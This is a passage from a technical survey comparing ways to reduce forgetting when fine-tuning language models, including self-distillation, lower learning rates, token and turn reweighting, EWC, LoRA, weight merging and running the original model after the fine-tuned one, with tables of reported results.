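Kim and colleagues think the same shortening helped in chemistry because the problems vary little. The chemistry set has only six main types of question, and the programming experiment trained and tested on the same 131 problems, with some of the tests hidden. A model can learn such tasks well without needing to express much doubt. When Kim and colleagues trained on 128 mathematics problems or fewer, the model also learned them quickly with SDPO and gave short answers, but the smaller the training set, the more its performance on unfamiliar problems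 fell.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found smaller losses in five reasoning models. They trained each with a self-teacher that saw full solutions and tested it on 90 competition problems, with up to 38,912 tokens per answer:

| Model | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −17% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −10% |
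| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −5% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1% |

The training answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which might itself have taught the models to stop early. A control makes it unlikely that this limit was the only cause. Under the same limit, Qwen3-1.7B improved to 39.2% when it learned from the larger Qwen3-8B that hadn't seen the solutions, but fell to 35.0% when that teacher had seen them.

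Kaur and colleagues describe the mechanism more broadly, as "fork suppression". A fork is a point in an answer where several continuations are plausible and lead to different lines of reasoning. They count a position as a fork if the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 0.25. About 8.3% of positions in Qwen3-4B's reasoning were forks when the teacher had no extra information, but only 3.5% were forks when the prompt included the full solution. A teacher given the solution therefore pushes the student towards a single path where the student would otherwise explore. In one correct solution, the teacher gave a score of −12.7 to a "but" that introduced a second thought.

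The trained models used fewer words of this kind, but the change was modest. Per thousand tokens, words for checking fell by 17%, while words for doubt and for going back fell by less than 5%. Kaur and colleagues state that their evidence doesn't establish that fork suppression caused the lower scores.

The damage was easy to miss when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. The trained models did as well as the originals or better under that limit, because their shorter reasoning fit within it. Their losses appeared when the limit was raised. A team should therefore test a reasoning model at the answer length it will allow in use.

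Several changes reduced the harm:

- **Less information for the teacher.** Giving it only the final answer, or a solution without the reasoning behind it, did less damage than a full solution. In the experiments by Kaur and colleagues, it also brought smaller gains on short answers.
- **Training with reasoning switched off.** Qwen3-4B kept its average score (59.0% against 59.1%) when the researchers disabled its reasoning mode in training and enabled it again for the test.
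- **A frozen teacher.** In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a teacher that followed the student at a rate of 5% per step made the losses worse. As the student grew more confident, so did the teacher, which then pushed the student further.
- **No scores on words of deliberation.** Kaur and colleagues report that a recent version of one self-distillation method leaves these tokens out of the loss to keep training stable.

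These results don't directly contradict those for SDFT. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical answers without any reasoning. SDFT raised its accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and shortened its answers by only 9%, while SFT lowered accuracy to 23.5% and shortened answers by 29%. But they tested that model only on medicine, so they would not have seen a loss on long mathematics problems.

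### When self-distillation is worth using

Researchers disagree about which part of self-distillation protects old abilities, partly because most studies change only one part at a time. In *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (September 2026), Zuin, Huet and colleagues varied three parts together across 1,200 training runs: who writes the training text, how fast the teacher follows the student, and the direction of the KL divergence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and a 3-billion-parameter Ministral model on five tasks. Two of the tasks contradict what the models had already learned. One of these is arithmetic in base nine, where 8 + 1 is written 10.

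They measured the gain on the new task separately from the change in the average score on five older benchmarks. They call the second measure retention, but it is a net change. Ordinary SFT scored highest on the new task in most cases. The exceptions were tool use and chemistry on Qwen, two of the tasks on which Shenfeld and colleagues had reported that SDFT learned more. Where SFT led, it lost between 3 and 21 points on the older benchmarks.

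To make the comparison fairer, Zuin and colleagues ran SFT at seven learning rates and compared its best trade-offs with 20 combinations of task and self-distillation method for each model. Self-distillation preserved more of the model's old abilities for the same gain on the new task in 17 of the 20 combinations on Qwen and 14 on Ministral. When they also chose self-distillation's learning rate by the score on the new task, the count for Ministral fell to 11. Self-distillation is therefore a good choice for a team that can accept a smaller gain to protect old abilities, though the advantage depends on the model.

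Scores on the older benchmarks differed by a median of less than one point between student-written and teacher-written answers, which suggests that a teacher close to the student protects old abilities more than on-policy text does. On the new task, the source of the text mattered little unless the task contradicted old habits, in which case teacher-written answers were better by a median of eight points. For example, a student that still counts in base ten writes a 9 early in its solution, and the teacher can then only give feedback on reasoning that has already gone wrong.

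How fast the teacher followed the student mattered on every task. As the rate increased, the gain on the new task rose and then fell, and at the fastest rate, 25% per step, Qwen ended at or below its original accuracy on all five tasks. On Qwen, the best rate depended on the task. A frozen teacher was nearly the best for tool use and chemistry, but training on base-nine arithmetic with a moving teacher gained 42 points on that task and lost only 0.6 points on the older benchmarks. Zuin and colleagues suggest that this variation in the best rate explains why Shenfeld and colleagues found a moving teacher better and Kim and colleagues found it worse.

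The direction of the KL divergence had the smallest effect on learning. KL(student‖teacher) preserved about half a point more on Qwen, but not on Ministral. None of the five older benchmarks requires long reasoning, so the study provides little evidence about whether any of these settings would prevent the losses in competition mathematics.

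## Limiting the update, merging weights and keeping both models

Replay and self-distillation need extra text or a second set of predictions during training. A simpler option is to limit how far the weights move, most directly by lowering the learning rate.

### The learning rate

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three open-weight models with 3 or 4 billion weights on about 10,000 medical calculations, each with a short patient note, a request (for a stroke-risk score, for example) and a worked answer. They measured general ability by the average score on IFEval, school mathematics and programming.

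Lowering the learning rate from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-6}$ reduced the models' average score on new calculations from 55.8% to 53.4%, but raised their average on the general tests from 38.1% to 69.2%. The Gemma model scored higher on both with the lower rate. Lin and colleagues point out that many studies reporting severe forgetting used rates of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ or $2 \times 10^{-5}$.

They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, an upper limit on the damage. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task,

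$$\text{rise in loss on old data} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each training step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. A smaller step shrinks only the second term, so the limit leaves room for some damage at any learning rate. In a related result, the largest safe step is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of improbable tokens per example. An example with a quarter as many such tokens could tolerate steps twice as large.

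This fits what happened when they trained models to judge how well a product matches a shopper's search. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ was clearly better than $5 \times 10^{-6}$ when the training answers included reasoning as well as a label, but the two rates did about equally well when the answers contained only a label.

Cho and colleagues tried five learning rates with Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of the Chinese stance task. Every run had 64 updates:

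| Learning rate | Change on the new task | Retention on four held-out tasks | Change on the worst held-out task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-7}$ | +12.01 | 97.02% | −0.49 |
| $3 \times 10^{-7}$ | +3.32 | 94.65% | −2.15 |
| $10^{-6}$ | +10.45 | 89.60% | −9.57 |
| $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | +9.67 | 82.22% | −19.63 |
| $10^{-5}$ | −2.05 | 32.88% | −63.18 |

At the highest rate, the model also got worse at the new task, so the training failed. The dip at $3 \times 10^{-7}$ is unreliable because the two runs at that rate differed by about ten points. Among the other rates, raising the rate lowered Retention without increasing learning.

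These numbers don't transfer to other models. In the replay experiments, Qwen3-4B gained about 27.8 points on the same stance task at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, which ruined the smaller model here. A team has to try several learning rates on its own model and data, and test the model's original abilities at each one.

Training at a low learning rate also takes longer. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek and colleagues pretrained models with 6 million weights on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until all reached the same loss. Lower rates caused less forgetting, with diminishing returns, and the number of steps was inversely proportional to the rate. If the same rule held for Tang and colleagues' nutrition model, cutting its rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ would raise the number of steps from 1,570 to about 15,700. A high learning rate during pretraining also reduced later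 forgetting, but a team that starts from somebody else's model can't change its pretraining rate.

### Giving less weight to surprising text

A lower learning rate shrinks every update. If improbable tokens cause most of the capability loss, it may be better to shrink only the updates from those tokens.

FLOW, a method from February 2025, does this for whole examples. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, measure the original model's loss $\ell_i$ on each training example before training starts. They then multiply the example's loss during training by

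$$w_i = \exp(-\ell_i/\tau)$$

where $\tau$ is the median loss. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on mathematics, its accuracy on GSM8K was 0.8% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, and it kept 5.4% more accuracy on older tasks. The weights never change, so an example that the original model found hard counts for little throughout training.

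Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), by Lin and colleagues, applies the same idea to single tokens and recalculates the weights at every step:

$$w_t = \max\left(e^{-\ell_t/\tau},\, w_{\min}\right) \qquad\qquad L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} w_t\,\ell_t$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the token's loss, $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch, and $\tau$ is the median of the examples' average losses. The floor $w_{\min}$ keeps the hardest tokens contributing to training. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses TALR as a baseline with the floor set at 0.01.

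The example answer "About 40 grams" from the start has an average loss of 1.80. If that is also the median of its batch, TALR changes the force on the logits as follows:

| Target token | Probability | Weight | Gradient size in SFT | Gradient size in TALR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0.15 |
| grams | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The share of "40" in the total force falls from 62% to 15%, even though the number is the only part of the answer the model can learn anything about nutrition from. If the rest of the batch is easier and $\tau$ is 0.4, the exponential gives "40" a weight of 0.00001, and only the floor keeps it in the training.

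Lin and colleagues recognise that the few hard tokens may be crucial, because most tokens in the medical answers were easy for their models, which still did badly on the calculations. One hard token was the number in a conversion factor for drug doses. They expect such tokens to gain weight as the model learns them. However, the weight depends on the ratio of $\ell_t$ to $\tau$, and $\tau$ also falls during training, so a hard token gains weight only if its loss falls faster than the typical loss.

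They compared TALR with five alternatives on the medical calculations. The figures are percentages, averaged over the three models:

| Method | New task, rate $10^{-6}$ | General, rate $10^{-6}$ | New task, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | General, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| L2 penalty on weight change | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| LoRA | 18.1 | 49.0 | 26.6 | 48.3 |
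| Averaging with the original weights | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

At the higher learning rate, TALR kept 12 more points of general ability than ordinary SFT and scored 1.7 points lower on the new task, which is a good tradeoff. At the lower rate, it kept 2.5 more points of general ability but scored 3.3 points lower on the new task. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored within a point of TALR at the higher rate on the new task and kept 19 more points of general ability. Lin and colleagues likewise recommend trying a lower rate first.

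### Weighting the turns of an agent

Down-weighting improbable tokens can harm a model's performance when those tokens contain the decisions it is supposed to learn. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning*, trained small Qwen models on records of agents fixing software bugs. They first tried DFT, an earlier method that multiplies each token's loss by its probability. Qwen3.5-4B fixed 54 of 89 test bugs before this training and 40 after it. DFT gave the most weight to filler words and fixed formatting, and little to improbable tokens, which included both stylistic quirks and the agent's actual choices.

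Their own method, Privilege-Guided SFT (PG-SFT), tries to separate the two. It gives one weight to each turn, meaning a stretch of reasoning together with the action it leads to:

1. The frozen original model reads the record up to that turn and assigns a probability $b_t$ to each token of the turn.
2. It does this again with a hint about the action in its prompt, which gives a second probability, $s_t$.
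3. The turn's weight $\alpha$ is the share of the missing probability that the hint supplies:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_t \max(s_t - b_t,\, 0)}{\sum_t (1 - b_t)}$$

4. Training then moves the model towards a mixture, with weight $\alpha$ on the example's token and $1-\alpha$ on the original model's own prediction.

Suppose a turn has two tokens with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and the hint raises the first to 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged. Then $\alpha$ is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and the target probability for the first token is 0.73 instead of the 1 that SFT would use.

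The table gives the number of problems that Qwen3.5-4B solved in at least one of three attempts:

| Training | Bug fixing (89) | Science (198) | Tool use (200) | Programming (120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 151 | 111 | 60 |
| SFT | 59 | 133 | 100 | 48 |
| SFT with a KL penalty | 57 | 130 | 105 | 44 |
| Same weight for every turn | 50 | 140 | 114 | 72 |
| PG-SFT | 59 | 150 | 111 | 61 |

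PG-SFT fixed as many bugs as SFT and left the other scores nearly unchanged. The KL penalty did not preserve those scores, although it reduced the measured distance from the original model by about 40%. This penalty applied to the new training text, whereas the penalties that worked well in replay applied to old text.

Li and colleagues credit the varying weights because a model trained with the average weight of 0.35 on every turn fixed nine fewer bugs than PG-SFT, though a gap of nine bugs out of 89 could be chance. On the three older tests, the constant-weight model solved 326 problems, while PG-SFT and the original model each solved 322. The varying weights therefore seem to have helped the model learn the new task more than keep its old abilities.

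The case for preservation is stronger with the second model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. SFT raised its bug fixes from 18 to 31 but cut its tool-use score from 102 to 48. PG-SFT raised bug fixes to 27 and the tool-use score to 110.

PG-SFT gives little weight to turns that remain surprising after the hint. This makes sense if the surprise comes from style, but the method would also give little weight to a new fact that the action doesn't reveal.

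### Elastic weight consolidation

Instead of changing how much each example counts, a team can use elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the 2017 method that makes important weights harder to change. It adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a single weight, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is its value before fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$ is the weight's importance, estimated from how much the model's log-probabilities on old data change when the weight changes. Suppose two weights have importances of 100 and 1, and each moves by 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the first move adds 0.5 to the loss and the second adds only 0.005, so training will mostly change the second weight.

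The importances are the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which was also used in the earlier estimates of random drift. EWC is therefore roughly a KL penalty on old data, except that it ignores how weights act together. If an output depends only on the sum of two weights, EWC penalises raising one and lowering the other by the same amount, even though the output doesn't change. If both weights rise by the same amount, EWC counts only half of the true divergence.

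Estimating how important each weight is for EWC requires old data or generated text to stand in for it. Teams with neither usually treat all weights as equally important, which turns EWC into the L2 penalty in Lin and colleagues' comparison. At the higher learning rate, that penalty saved about 1.5 points of general ability. A stronger penalty might have saved more but would also have restricted what the model could learn.

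### LoRA

LoRA restricts the form of the update. To each frozen matrix of original weights $W$, it adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank is 16, then $B$ has 16 columns, $A$ has 16 rows, and together they contain 131,072 weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$. A higher rank lets the layer change in more independent directions.

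The title of a 2024 paper by Dan Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, is also its main finding. Thede and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained medium-sized models on their legal mixture with different LoRA ranks. Higher ranks improved performance in law but increased forgetting across the abilities in CapTrack. LoRA let them choose how much legal performance to give up for less forgetting, but it did not improve the trade-off itself.

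Marek and colleagues found that their model with 205 million weights gained less in mathematics with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and its loss on general web text rose more. They used the same learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for both methods, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. Their model was also far smaller than those in CapTrack, and they measured forgetting by loss on pretraining text instead of by tests of ability. Any of these differences might explain the disagreement.

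The results from Lin and colleagues make LoRA look worse than it probably is. For Gemma with LoRA, they report a general score of 12.41% at both learning rates, although its scores on the new task differ by 16 points. Such a coincidence suggests a fault in the evaluation. The averages for the two Qwen models alone are more informative:

| Training of the Qwen models | New task | General |
|---|---|---|
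| LoRA, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 20.5% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning, rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 56.2% | 43.8% |
| Full fine-tuning, rate $10^{-6}$ | 52.2% | 70.2% |

At the same learning rate, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning, as Biderman and colleagues claimed. But full fine-tuning at the lower rate learned more and forgot less than LoRA. LoRA would probably have learned more at a higher rate, and it may then have forgotten more too. A fair test has to compare the methods at equal performance on the new task.

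### Merging the old and new weights

A team can also fine-tune first and repair the model afterwards by moving its weights part of the way back. The simplest form of merging is linear interpolation:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, merging moves each weight a quarter of the way back to its original value, so a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.20 to 0.30 ends at 0.275. Merging takes very little computing, and a team can try many values of $\alpha$ without training again. However, a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so moving them a quarter of the way back may restore much more or much less than a quarter of the old behaviour. The merged model can also be worse than both the original and the fine-tuned model.

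Thede and colleagues merged their legal models with the originals using TIES, a variant that discards the smaller weight changes. Giving the fine-tuned weights a larger share improved performance in law but increased forgetting, the same trade-off as with LoRA. Averaging also looks unattractive in Lin and colleagues' comparison. At the higher learning rate, it raised the general score from 38.1% to 64.4% but lowered accuracy on the medical calculations from 55.8% to 40.1%. Ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored higher than the averaged model on both.

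Harmon and colleagues found merging even less reliable. They interpolated between each of three fine-tuned models with 7 billion weights and the model it came from. For Qwen2.5-Coder and OpenThinker3, adding even a small share of the old weights made the fine-tuned model worse, severely so for OpenThinker3. The earlier OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but lost a moderate number of answers it had got right before the merge.

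They suggest that their models had moved too far from the originals for interpolation to work. They also merged only two sets of weights at a time, while earlier studies often merged eight or more. The first explanation would fit the milder results from Thede and colleagues, who trained for only one epoch. A team could test it by merging checkpoints from different points in one training run and checking whether the later ones merge worse.

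### Letting the original model answer last

All these methods produce one set of weights that has to handle both the new task and the original capabilities. In SFT-as-context, Tang and colleagues instead keep both the original and fine-tuned models unchanged. The fine-tuned model first answers the user's request. The original model then receives the request, this answer, and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors. The user sees the original model's reply.

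To measure how well this works, they define a recovery rate. If $s_{\text{old}}$, $s_{\text{SFT}}$ and $s_{\text{both}}$ are the scores of the original model, the fine-tuned model and the combination, then

$$R = \frac{s_{\text{both}} - \min(s_{\text{old}},\, s_{\text{SFT}})}{\left|s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{SFT}}\right|} \times 100\%$$

On CoQA, the original models scored 95.9, the fine-tuned programming models 62.2 and the combination 93.1. The combination recovered 30.9 of the 33.7 points between the other two, a recovery rate of 91.7%. A rate of 0% means the combination only matched the worse model, and 100% means it matched the better one. For errors, where lower is better, the result is subtracted from 100%.

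Across the 19 pairs of models whose forgetting they had measured, the combination kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses in general ability. Some of the results were:

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Combination | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 | 95.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 | 94.1% |
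| Error in nutrition estimates | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 | 89.2% |
| IFEval, mathematics models | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 | 91.6% |
| Format rules in mathematics problems | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 | 85.1% |
| Exactly three comment lines | 31.5 | 19.1 | 31.1 | 96.6% |
| Recognise input that is not food | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 | 98.9% |

A model can have a high recovery rate and still score poorly. On the test of comment lines, the combination recovered 96.6% of the gap but failed more than two thirds of the time, because the original model did too. The average recovery rate of 94.2% includes 116.2% on a planning test, where the combination scored higher than both models. Without that test, the average is 92.0%.

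The method is most useful when a single request calls for the strengths of both models. When users described meals in languages other than English, the original model usually replied in the right language but had an average error of 85.6. The fine-tuned model cut the error to 59.6 but used the right language only 1.9% of the time. The combination had an error of 63.6 and used the right language 73.7% of the time, a result that sending each request to just one of the models could not have produced.

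A second attempt at the answer does not explain the results. When the original model read its own first answer instead, its error on English meals stayed at 36.6. When the fine-tuned model read its own first answer, it recognised only 17.9% of the inputs that were not food. Tang and colleagues also measured attention, the weight a model gives each earlier token as it writes. In a Gemma model, 37% of the attention went to the fine-tuned model's answer when the input was a meal, but only 15% when it was not. This suggests the original model can detect when the answer is relevant, though attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses.

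Most of the remaining losses came from small models. Qwen2.5-7B often broke the format rules by copying only the final boxed answer to a mathematics problem. It scored 7.5 points lower on those rules than it did alone, while the 32B version scored 1.8 points lower.

The model that gives the final answer doesn't have to be the original version of the fine-tuned model. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model from Google, had an average error of 17.44 on the English meals. Its error fell to 14.08 after it read answers from a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, whose own error was 16.46.

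The main drawback is that every request has to run through two models, one after the other. The final reply can't begin until the fine-tuned model finishes, which can take a while if that model reasons at length. Tang and colleagues call the overhead modest compared with running the fine-tuned model alone. But both sets of weights also have to stay in memory, which roughly doubles the memory needed if every weight was fine-tuned. With LoRA, the two models share the frozen original weights, so the second model adds very little.
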